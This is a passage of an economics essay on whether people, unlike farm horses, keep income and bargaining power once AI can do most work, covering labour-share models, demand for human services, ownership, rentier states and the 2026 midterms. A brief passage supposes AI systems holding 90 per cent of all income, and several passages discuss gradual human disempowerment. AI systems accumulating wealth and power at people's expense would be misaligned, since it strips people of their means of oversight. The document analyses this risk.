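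Goldman Sachs estimated in January that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of workers. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by October the economist Joseph Briggs had raised this to as much as 9 per cent, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3 per cent.

Briggs also found that companies tend to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good times, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, each percentage-point rise in national unemployment went with an extra 4 per cent fall in employment over five years. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another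 year. The lack of a recession may partly explain this calm. The Depression slowed the spread of tractors, but a recession could speed up the spread of AI because employers can use it without buying an expensive machine.

There are also good reasons for the calm besides timing. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the United States now has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging and a shortage of radiologists. It cites the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person has to do together. New occupations also help. Edwards reports Goldman's estimate that only 40 per cent of American workers are in occupations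 that existed 85 years ago.

The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects AI to amplify what people can do instead of replacing them, unless there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Goldman's estimate has a similar limit, because it assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 per cent in total. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of AGI within 20 years, by contrast, the economy ends up growing by 18 per cent every year.

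The 2026 figures are good evidence that AI which can do part of many jobs has not caused mass unemployment, but we can learn little from them about AGI, because optimistic and pessimistic models both allow for a calm period like this one. In the model with two kinds of production, AI has no effect on wages until automated production starts to attract capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until most tasks are automated. Similarly, the number of horses and mules on American farms did not peak until sixteen years after tractors went on sale.

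Investment may give an earlier warning than layoffs, since American breeders cut back on foals years before farmers gave up their horses. Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, according to Goldman figures reported by Lichtenberg, but that total includes both computing power that helps people work and computing power that replaces them. A lasting fall in what employers spend on equipping and training people would be a clearer sign.

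## Whether people would keep paying for human work as such

Some parents would want a human teacher for their child even if an AI taught just as well. Similarly, millions of American horses exist because riders and racegoers want horses, not just transport. If enough buyers want a person to do the work, people could keep paid work however good machines become. Most models of wages after AGI leave out this demand by assuming that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. Economists disagree about how much of the economy such demand could support.

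### Albrecht's minimum share for labour

In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) asks what would have to happen for demand for human labour to disappear. His May post summarises a working paper that he describes as mostly basic accounting. The paper relies on embodied labour, which is all the human work in a product's supply chain. A cup of coffee embodies the work of the barista, the roaster, the farmer, the lorry driver and the people who built the lorry. Economists can add this up with the method that won Leontief the Nobel prize.

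Let $s_i$ be the share of all spending that goes to activity $i$, and $e_i$ the share of each dollar spent there that ends up paying human workers somewhere in the supply chain. Labour's share of income is then

$$S = \sum_i s_i e_i$$

Labour's share reaches zero only if nothing people buy has any human work in it. No industry is close to that yet. In a June 2026 debate on Patel's podcast, the economist Philip Trammell said that about half the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour when the whole supply chain is included.

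Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, including software, law, medicine and most management. The other 15 per cent of spending goes to things like elder care, live performance, therapy and skilled trades, and at least 30 per cent of that money pays for human labour. Labour's share is then at least

$$S \geq 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045$$

or 4.5 per cent. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as firm as the two numbers he assumed. His 15 per cent includes surgery and skilled trades, where customers mostly want a good result. If robots became better surgeons and plumbers, much of that spending could go to them. The 30 per cent could shrink too. A clinic might use AI for everything except telling patients their diagnosis, and if only 5 per cent of the money then paid for human work, the minimum would drop to 0.75 per cent. The calculation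 also needs 15 per cent of all spending, including investment. If half of all spending went on machines building more machines, 15 per cent of the rest would give labour a minimum of only 2.25 per cent.

Albrecht also takes "humans become horses" to mean no human labour at all, a very demanding test that even horses don't meet, since some still herd cattle. He writes that people had nothing equivalent involving horses to spend the savings from mechanization on, but some of the money went to riding and racing, which support far fewer horses than farm work did.

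### From a share of income to a wage

Albrecht rightly points out that labour's share can fall while demand for labour rises, because the economy may be growing faster than the share is shrinking. The average worker's pay is

$$w = \frac{S \times Y}{N}$$

where $Y$ is total income and $N$ the number of workers. Workers now receive about 60 per cent of income. If their share fell to 4.5 per cent and their number stayed the same, the economy would have to become about 13 times as large to keep average pay where it is. That would take 88 years at 3 per cent annual growth, 27 years at 10 per cent, or 10 years at 30 per cent. If the share fell faster than that, pay would drop in the meantime.

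Average pay can also be a poor guide to what most workers earn. If a tenth of workers, such as famous performers, earned 90 per cent of all labour income, the economy would have to be 120 times as large for the remaining workers to earn, on average, what workers earn today.

### Imas's case for the relational sector

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects people to want more human work as they get richer. In the spring 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that buyers value more because a person was involved, including nursing, teaching and hospitality as well as art.

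His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided it had gone too far, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credits handwritten notes on cups with keeping customers longer, but he also credits ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so the example doesn't show how much the human contact was worth.

Imas has broader evidence from the long shift of spending from farm goods to manufactured goods and then to services. A 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri found that over 75 per cent of this shift came from people wanting different things as they grew richer, rather than from changes in prices. Rich households today also spend a larger share of their money on services. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap was much larger for restaurants,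 entertainment and education.

These figures show that richer people want more services, but not that they want a person to provide them. Until recently, anyone who wanted a meal cooked or a child taught had to pay for human work, whether or not they cared that a person did it. The same problem affects Imas's estimate that relational industries employ nearly 50 million Americans. Some patients would choose a human nurse over an equally good robot, but hospitals employ nurses now because no such robot exists.

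Albrecht's evidence from software has a similar weakness. He finds that labour receives 67 per cent of value added in the industries that use the most software and 55 per cent in those that use the least. Past software mostly helped office staff do their jobs, so we can learn little from these figures about AI that could do the jobs itself.

### Experiments on human and AI-made work

Experiments can separate the wish for a human maker from the wish for a good product. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) reports experiments in which people would pay more for a good when the researchers barred others from buying it. According to Imas, participants would pay roughly twice as much when they learned that a randomly chosen group could not have the product. Participants were anonymous, so they were not paying to impress anyone.

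Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether this desire for exclusivity also applies to AI-made art. Participants bid real money for a physical art print. The researchers told some groups that a person had made it and others that AI had, and described it as either the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy raised the human-made print's value by 44 per cent and the AI-made print's by 21 per cent. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises.

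The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The essay doesn't give the number of participants, and Imas later said on Patel's podcast that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print, which conflicts with the 21 per cent figure. The percentages compare a unique print with a common one by the same kind of maker, so they don't measure how much extra people pay for human art. If a human print and an AI print each sold for $100 as one of 500, the unique human print would sell for $144 and the unique AI print for $121. Lessons and nursing care are not collectables, so this result is weak evidence of what teachers and nurses could earn.

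There is much more evidence that people think less of creative work when they believe AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants consistently rated creative writing lower if they thought AI had written it or helped. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes similar results for paintings, music and news headlines. Columbia Business School researchers ran six experiments with 2,965 people, and in one of them participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. But the school reports that the human label raised a work's value only when people saw it next to AI art. If buyers stopped making that comparison, the advantage might disappear.

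People's ratings don't always match what they are willing to pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people part of a short story, labelled as the work of either a person or an AI, and asked how much they would pay or work to read the rest. Participants rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more. People who need a picture for a website usually don't care who made it, and Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI-generated images crowded out human-made ones in a real image marketplace, while quality and variety improved.

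The case for human work is probably stronger where the buyer meets the worker, as in care and teaching. Buyers can also check that a nurse is human more easily than they can check that a person made a painting. But there is little direct evidence about these jobs. Imas said on the podcast that economists would need to ask customers what they would pay to keep a person in each part of a service, and that economists don't yet have such data.

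### How large the human premium has to be

If machines could do a job for almost nothing, the extra that customers pay for a person would have to cover that person's living costs. Suppose these come to $20 an hour. A barista who serves 40 people an hour can earn that if each customer pays 50 cents extra. A singer needs only a cent an hour from each of 2,000 listeners. A carer who looks after one patient needs all $20 from that patient.

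A mild preference for people could keep singers and baristas in work, but one singer can satisfy many listeners. Care and private teaching could employ far more people because each worker serves only a few customers, but those customers would need to strongly prefer a person and have enough money to pay for one.

### Trammell's case for and against labour

Trammell gives both sides of the argument in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He starts with a model in which people like machine-made goods much more than human work, but labour ends up with nearly all the income. Someone who consumes $K$ units of machine-made goods and $L$ units of human work gets satisfaction of

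$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

The first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the first bit of human work. But people tire of any good as they get more of it, and machines can multiply while the number of workers stays the same. If $L$ stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, spending divides as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person ($K$) | Share of spending that goes to human work |
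|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

A person with a warehouse full of cars and clothes would rather have a concert ticket than another full warehouse. But Trammell thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero in the long run. Albrecht counts four forces in Trammell's argument: new kinds of machine-made goods, the time it takes to enjoy human services, competition from other scarce things, and ever cheaper machines. But Trammell thinks cheaper machines might help labour, because human work could then become the main thing in short supply. He also makes a further argument about how rich people compete for status.

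Human work would stay scarce, but so would beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. Demand for weapons, lawyers and advertising may never run out, because each side wants more than its rivals have. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of American output today, slightly less than mining.

Time could be a bigger problem. An evening at a concert is an evening away from everything else, so the better the alternatives get, the more the concert costs. Trammell writes this as

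$$u = (1-L)N(1-e^{-K}) + L$$

where $L$ is now the share of a person's time spent on human services and $N$ is the quality of machine-made goods. A little more time with a human performer adds satisfaction at a rate of 1 and gives it up at a rate of $N(1-e^{-K})$. Once the second number exceeds 1, people would not choose the human service even if it were free. Most people would likewise turn down a free ride on a slow horse if they had a car. This argument threatens wages as well as labour's share, because no pay cut could win the customers back.

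This argument is more convincing for entertainment than for care. A patient who needs washing has to spend the time anyway, so the only choice is between a nurse and a robot. Better technology can also make time with people more enjoyable, as modern sound equipment has done for concerts, but Trammell expects it to improve robot performances at least as much.

Status may not be a safer source of demand for human work. Rich people can show off with a large human staff, but they can also compete by owning football teams or rocket companies, or by having the most money. Those who compete in these other ways keep investing, so they end up with a growing share of all wealth.

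### Coca-Cola and the Mongolian singer

Trammell's strongest argument is that inventors keep giving people new things to want. He compares human work to the original Coca-Cola, which has loyal customers and a single producer that can limit supply. Americans now buy many times more fizzy drinks per person than a century ago. Companies invented many different drinks, and Coca-Cola's share of spending fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today. If all the new drinks had been 7Up, people would have tired of it and Coca-Cola's share would have risen.

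He makes the same point about Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones instead.

The Coca-Cola example also shows that an amount can rise while its share falls. If the market grew fivefold per person, a fall in Coca-Cola's share from 50 to 20 per cent would leave Americans buying twice as much of it as before. Likewise, total pay could grow while labour's share fell. Trammell accepts this and thinks that wages would rise in the simplest models.

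Albrecht replies that new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. This is a good answer to the claim that labour's share will reach exactly zero, but it allows the share to become very small. Imas argues that the Mongolian example is too narrow, because human services include teaching and care as well as singing. He also thinks the decline of craft work during industrialization shows only that most families couldn't yet afford to choose their shirts by who made them. He cites billionaires, who spend heavily on art and on handmade clothes and food, as evidence of what people buy once they have the money.

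In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell answers that since the Dark Ages, rich people have probably spent a larger share of their money on human work than poor people have. People are now hundreds of times richer on average, but they still spend almost nothing on human performers. The purchases of today's billionaires are therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once new products are available.

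Both economists cite work by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. He also found that labour's share of income fell anyway, because technology kept creating new uses for capital. That favours Trammell's view of the long run, although Imas notes that changes in accounting may explain the fall. Imas claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it won't decline. His claim is more plausible for the next few decades than for an economy in which machines can both invent and make products.

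### Buyers also need an income

Unlike horses, people pay one another for work, so human workers are also customers, and losing their income could reduce the demand for other people's work. Patel described the problem as a leak, because people would spend part of their income on one another and part on machine-made goods, but machines making goods for other machines would have no reason to spend anything on people.

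Suppose people receive income $R$ from shares, rents or government payments, earn wages $W$ from one another, and spend a fraction $h$ of their total income on human work. Then

$$W = h(R+W), \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{h}{1-h}R$$

If $h$ is a fifth, every dollar from outside supports 25 cents of wages. If $R$ is zero, the only stable wage is zero, however much people like one another's company, because the money they spend on food and electricity doesn't come back. Thailand's elephant camps faced a similar problem when tourists still liked elephants but could not travel. Imas limits his argument to rich countries for a related reason, and worries about poorer countries that depend on exporting standardised goods.

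Total spending on human work also depends on how widely income is shared. Twenty families with $50,000 each who spend a fifth of it on human work pay $200,000 in wages. If one family receives the whole million, reinvests 90 per cent and spends half of the rest on human work, it pays only $50,000, even though human work is a much larger share of its consumption. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centres.

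Imas answered that rich people have usually spent their fortunes or given them away, and that investment will become less attractive if people have enough of what machines make. Trammell thought that a few people who never have enough could still come to own most of the wealth, especially if they lived much longer or left it to institutions that kept investing.

AI systems that owned wealth might have no taste for human work, and Imas said he saw no reason to expect them to have one. Suppose AI systems received 90 per cent of all income and people received the other 10 per cent, including their wages. If people spent a fifth of their income on human work, labour's share would be 2 per cent of all income, less than half of Albrecht's minimum.

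## What gives people leverage that animals never had

If machines come to generate most of the world's income, people's livelihoods will depend on what they own and what they can negotiate. A farmer decided alone whether to keep a horse, and the horse had no way to bargain. People can refuse offers, but refusing helps them only if it makes someone else worse off.

### What a refusal costs the employer

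In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two sides would divide the gain from a deal if either could walk away. Each gets its outside option plus a share of whatever the deal adds. For a job, let $r$ be the lowest daily wage the worker will accept, $m$ what the employer would pay to have a machine do the same work, and $\beta$ the worker's share of the gain. The wage is then

$$w = r + \beta\,(m - r)$$

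If $m$ is lower than $r$, there is no deal. If the two sides bargain equally well, $\beta$ is one half, which also maximizes the product of their gains, $(w-r)(m-w)$.

Suppose a worker's keep is 30 a day, so a job that pays less is not worth taking, and the two sides split the gain equally:

| Cost of the machine | Gain from a deal | Wage | Employer's loss if the worker refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
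| 80 | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| 40 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| 20 | none | no deal | none |

The worker is equally good at the job in all three cases. When the machine's cost drops from 80 to 40, the wage falls by 36 per cent, but the employer's loss from a refusal falls by 80 per cent. Workers can therefore lose most of their leverage while their pay still looks tolerable.

Now suppose the machine costs 20, but the worker receives 30 a day from shares. The shares let the worker eat again, with or without a job, but they don't restore the leverage that came from labour, because the employer still loses nothing if the worker refuses. Someone whose keep is already paid for might also work for less than 30. If the worker would accept any pay at all, an equal split of the 20 gives a wage of 10 and a total income of 40. That is more than the 35 the worker earned when the machine cost 40, but a strike would cost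 the employer only 10 a day.

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) explains how AI could weaken people's bargaining position. An engineer who alone understands a factory's old boiler has leverage because nobody can take the knowledge out of her head and sell it. Once software holds the same knowledge, the factory can own it, copy it and do without her. Economists had already shown that people who control an asset others cannot do without get more income and more say in decisions. Useful knowledge has been such an asset, spread among millions of people, and AI could move control of much of it to a few owners.

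### Horses that owned the tractors

Tabarrok argues that people will fare better than horses partly because people own the AIs. American horses might have fared better if they had owned the tractors that replaced them. One of Tabarrok's readers, who rejected most of his argument, agreed that the ownership point would hold even if machines were better than people at everything.

A horse could not have lived on the income from one tractor. Competition between tractor owners would have passed most of the tractor's benefit to people who bought cheaper food, and left each owner only an ordinary return on the price of the machine. A Fordson cost $395 in 1922, so at a return of 5 per cent it would have earned its owner about $20 a year. If a horse's upkeep was $1 a day, as in the earlier invented example, the horse would have needed to own about 18 Fordsons.

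A person who needs $30,000 a year would likewise have to own $600,000 of shares at a 5 per cent return. AGI might raise returns greatly, and at 20 per cent $150,000 would be enough. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, adds that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, probably because they could hire better managers. This difference matters more as capital earns a larger share of income. *Who owns the robots rules the world*, an article from IZA World of Labor, suggests that workers should own part of the robots that replace them, but this would work well only for those who could afford a large enough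 part.

Owners can also lose their leverage. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and largely controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to people who had started with a small loan and a single mill. If existing owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth in each round of growth, they still have about 90 per cent after ten rounds, but if they capture half, which Beren thinks is closer to the truth, they have 0.1 per cent.

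That calculation is too harsh, because it treats all wealth as new in every round and assumes that old owners never buy into new businesses. Some landowners did very well out of coal or city land. Still, many aristocrats kept comfortable incomes long after they stopped running the country, which shows that people can lose power and remain financially secure. Beren expects something similar for people with AI. They could become much richer while their share of the economy shrinks and the managers of their investments, human or artificial, make the important decisions.

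Property is the best replacement for a wage because it does not depend on anyone needing the owner's labour, but someone has to enforce it. Working animals could not have called on the law to protect their property, even if they had owned any. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that owners can be safe without any force of their own, because everyone who owns something has a reason to oppose theft. The other 49 states could change the law and take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of non-federal wealth, but they do not. If they did, every state would worry about being next. This is a good reason to expect property to last, although Alaskans also have two senators and many friends and relatives in the other states. Groups without such connections, such as indigenous peoples under colonial rule, have often lost their land to neighbours who continued to respect one another's property.

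### Planning while there is still something to trade

A horse in 1915 could not have known that its price was about to halve, but breeders saw the change coming and acted on it for their own benefit. People can do the same for themselves, by saving or by trading the leverage they have now for a lasting claim.

The worker in the example earns 55 a day and needs only 30 of it, while the machine costs 80. If the worker put the other 25 into shares that return 5 per cent a year, the shares would provide an income of 30 a day after about 16 years. If the wage were 35 from the start, the worker could save only 5 a day, and reaching the same income would take about 40 years. Foresight is therefore worth much more to people who act on it early.

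A contract can do the same thing faster. In 1960, dockworkers on the American west coast agreed to let employers bring in new machinery in return for employer-funded early retirement and guaranteed earnings for the remaining workers. Cargo still could not move without the dockworkers, so the employers had a reason to pay. Ten years later, with containers spreading, the same promise would probably have been harder to get. Once signed, such a promise holds even if the employer stops needing the workers, as long as courts enforce it and the company stays solvent.

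People don't always use their foresight. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected a major impact on themselves. Some of those who didn't expect one may be right, since retired respondents, for example, have no jobs to lose. But people who think AI will mainly affect others have little reason to bargain over it.

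### Strikes, soldiers and the number of workers

A mule can refuse to move, but mules have never coordinated a strike. Strikes depend more directly than other forms of leverage on somebody needing the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect unions to lose bargaining power once employers can use AI instead of workers, and think it would be easy to staff industries that people now avoid working in on moral grounds. Boycotts would remain effective longer, because they depend on people having money to spend.

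Refusing to fight has mattered as much as refusing to work. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated weapons and surveillance would remove this restraint and might let a government stop a protest before it grew. Brynjolfsson and McAfee count the ability to revolt as people's last advantage over horses, but revolt would be much less effective against an army that did not need people.

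Changes in weapons have shifted power before. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient armies. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and this elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, so massed infantry took over, and economic inequality fell. Whether AI weapons concentrate power as bronze did or spread it as iron did may depend on how many people can afford them.

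People also decide how many children to have, whereas owners decided how many horses to breed. People keep this freedom even if nobody needs their labour, but it gives them leverage only if their labour is hard to replace. After the Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348–49, the surviving labourers could demand higher wages. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but they rose anyway over the following decades. Landlords had no machines that could replace the missing workers. With cheap AGI, a smaller population could not push wages above the cost of having AGI do the same work.

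Even then, scarcity was not enough by itself, because being needed gives someone leverage only if they are also free to leave or refuse. In much of eastern Europe, where land was plentiful and workers were few, landlords later tied peasants to the land and made them work for nothing. Demand for American horses was about as high in 1918 as it had ever been, but the horses got nothing beyond their feed.

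### The argument that rights lapse when rulers stop needing people

Voting seems a safer source of leverage than striking because the right to vote doesn't depend on productivity. Students and pensioners have it too. *How to Count AIs* (a 2026 paper on the legal status of AI agents) relies on this when it argues that the remedies for disempowerment will be political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

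The pessimists doubt that votes would remain effective. Brynjolfsson writes that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but the people who received it would be "in a weak bargaining position" if the owners of the technology changed their minds. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by how well they imitate people. It is a trap because people without power also lack the means to gain it. He compares it with free trade, where economists recommended opening borders and using part of the gains to compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners gained influence and never paid the compensation. Those workers could vote throughout, and many eventually backed politicians who promised tariffs. Their votes had an effect, but it came late and was not the compensation they had been promised.

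Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people influence governments openly, by voting, and less visibly, because governments need them to work, pay taxes and fight. The less visible influence may have mattered more, since states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did the work and guarded the borders, and the companies running it paid the taxes, a government could still hold elections but would lose little by ignoring voters. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a country that kept people in the important jobs might fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

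In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine apply similar reasoning to everyone with power, including companies. They write that the powerful look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people can threaten their hold on power. AI could remove the first reason and weaken the second. This complicates the hope that people will keep jobs because others want a person to do them. Parents may well want human teachers, but a government that no longer gains from educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

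Some versions of this argument make people's decline true by definition. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) measures human economic power as people's share of all labour income, including what AI "earns" by working. That share reaches zero when AI does all the work, even if every person lives comfortably on income from stocks. This is a fair measure of leverage from labour, but it leaves out people's other sources of leverage.

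### What oil states show

The best evidence for the pessimists comes from countries that depend on oil or minerals. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments rely on income from a resource instead of taxing what citizens produce. On average, these countries grow more slowly and are poorer than countries with more varied economies.

The averages hide large differences between countries. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who faced a serious threat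 of revolt spent money on hospitals and schools to keep the peace, while rulers who didn't could keep the money.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI use, misses this difference when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Omanis did well out of oil, and the question is why their ruler shared the wealth. If he did so because he feared revolt, Oman's example is not very reassuring, since AI could make revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine also point out that a ruler who pays people off out of fear can stop when the fear passes.

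Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the whole population benefits. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, where elections were well established long before AI.

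But Norwegians still work. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, so most of the rest has to come from people and businesses in the ordinary economy. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but it doesn't show that a democracy would keep doing so if it needed nothing from its citizens. Small Gulf states such as Qatar are closer to that situation. Foreigners do most of the work there, while the small minority who are citizens receive well-paid public jobs and generous benefits. The people the economy needs most have the fewest rights, the opposite of what a simple version of the pessimists' theory predicts. But the rulers need the citizens' loyalty, and no Gulf state has yet had machines that could replace it.

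### People who keep claims after they stop working

Hundreds of millions of pensioners live partly or wholly on payments from people who no longer need their work. Carvalho writes that rich countries built their welfare states to head off socialist revolution, which fits the pessimists' view that rulers give only when they are afraid. He also notes that these commitments kept growing, and he thinks many have become unaffordable. The growth continued long after revolution had stopped being a serious threat in most of those countries. Elections are the most obvious reason, since politicians who cut pensions tend to lose votes.

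Pensioners also have the support of the workers who pay for pensions, because those workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone instead lived on payments from the owners of AI, few of those owners would expect to need such payments one day. But almost every voter would depend on the payments, so a party that wanted to cut them could hardly win a fair election. The danger would be that elections stopped being fair, or that the winners could no longer make the owners of AI obey.

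Southern American states took the vote from most of their Black citizens around 1900, while their farms depended on those citizens' labour. Being needed as workers did not protect their vote, so the loss of that need might matter less than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But the same history also shows that a government can take away rights people already have, and winning these back took about seventy years and a great deal of courage.

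The usual remedy is to tax AI, and *Position* urges governments to do so soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that lives on AI taxes no longer depends on its citizens' earnings, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Much depends on who controls the money. Alaskans voted two to one to put their oil fund into the state constitution, which makes it harder for a later government to abolish. A payment that a minister can easily cancel gives people much less security, even if it is larger. The best time to write strong rules would be while the government still needs people's taxes and work, for the same reason that the dockworkers did well to bargain in 1960.

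### What advocates won for animals

Animals have sometimes gained security without any leverage of their own. Britain's Parliament outlawed cruelty to horses, cattle and sheep in 1822, when horses were about as useful as they had ever been. The law let courts punish a carter for beating a horse, but did not require anyone to keep a horse that was no longer worth its feed. Anti-cruelty laws could not have prevented the decline in farm horses after tractors arrived, because most of it came from people breeding fewer foals.

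American military dogs eventually got something closer to a pension. Before 2000, the armed forces put them down when they retired, according to the U.S. Army's *New lives for old dogs* (2014). The change began with an ageing dog called Robby. The campaign group PETA says in *Retired Military Dogs Enjoy Greener Pastures* (2000) that it wrote to military bases and others on Robby's behalf, and that a resulting article in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes caught the attention of Congressman Roscoe Bartlett.

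Bartlett's bill, introduced in the U.S. Congress as *H.R. 5314* (2000), would have ended the routine killing of retired dogs and required the armed forces to offer suitable dogs for adoption. The version that became law six weeks later, *Public Law 106-446* (2000), was weaker. It allowed the Secretary of Defense to offer the dogs for adoption but did not require it, and it did not ban the killing. It did require a yearly report on how many dogs the forces had put down and why.

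Congress strengthened the law over the next two decades, according to the notes to *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. It added military horses in 2006, changed "may" to "shall" in 2015, and added mules and donkeys in 2019. Retiring dogs now get a full veterinary check and any treatment they need, including for stress, and their former handlers have priority to adopt them. But Congress dropped the yearly report in 2011, which made it harder for outsiders to check how the animals were treated.

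So protection can grow even when the protected can do nothing in return. But the dogs were an unusually easy case because there were few of them, homes cost the government little, and the soldiers who had served with them were fond of them and easy for politicians to sympathise with. Nobody passed a similar law for the millions of farm horses of the 1920s, whose upkeep would have been very expensive. People who depended entirely on the goodwill of others would be in the dogs' position, but in far greater numbers and with more expensive needs, though AI might make those needs cheap to meet. Even so, the dogs' supporters in Congress decided what was good for them, and the dogs could not object when the first law fell short.

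### Voters and AI money in November 2026

Human voters can object, and many did in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Groups funded by AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $250 million to influence who would write the rules for their industries, using super PACs, organisations that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The newsletter writer Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the candidates they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They also backed many winners in safe seats, but those candidates would have won anyway. White's fuller account nine days later, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), also found that most of the groups' money in competitive races had gone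 to losers.

Voters' anger was partly about AI itself. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) notes that AI questions were also directly on the ballot. By late October, the AI industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from voters of both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

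Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in 2026 lost, and the groups' largest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These losses don't prove that voters beat the AI industry, because it was a terrible year for Republicans in general. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats took both houses of Congress, gaining at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. Many of the candidates the super PACs supported might have lost whoever had paid for their advertisements.

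The elections are still good evidence against the idea that money from AI already decides who governs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. Voters who dislike what is happening could interrupt that progress by blocking data centres or electing people who will regulate AI companies.

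But nearly all these voters live in households that work and pay taxes, and the government still needs that work and tax revenue. The elections therefore cannot show how much a vote would be worth if the government needed neither. They are evidence that people have leverage now, which they could use to secure property, pensions or constitutional rules that would outlast their usefulness as workers. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and any AI law it passes will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

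## If AI systems themselves decide what to keep

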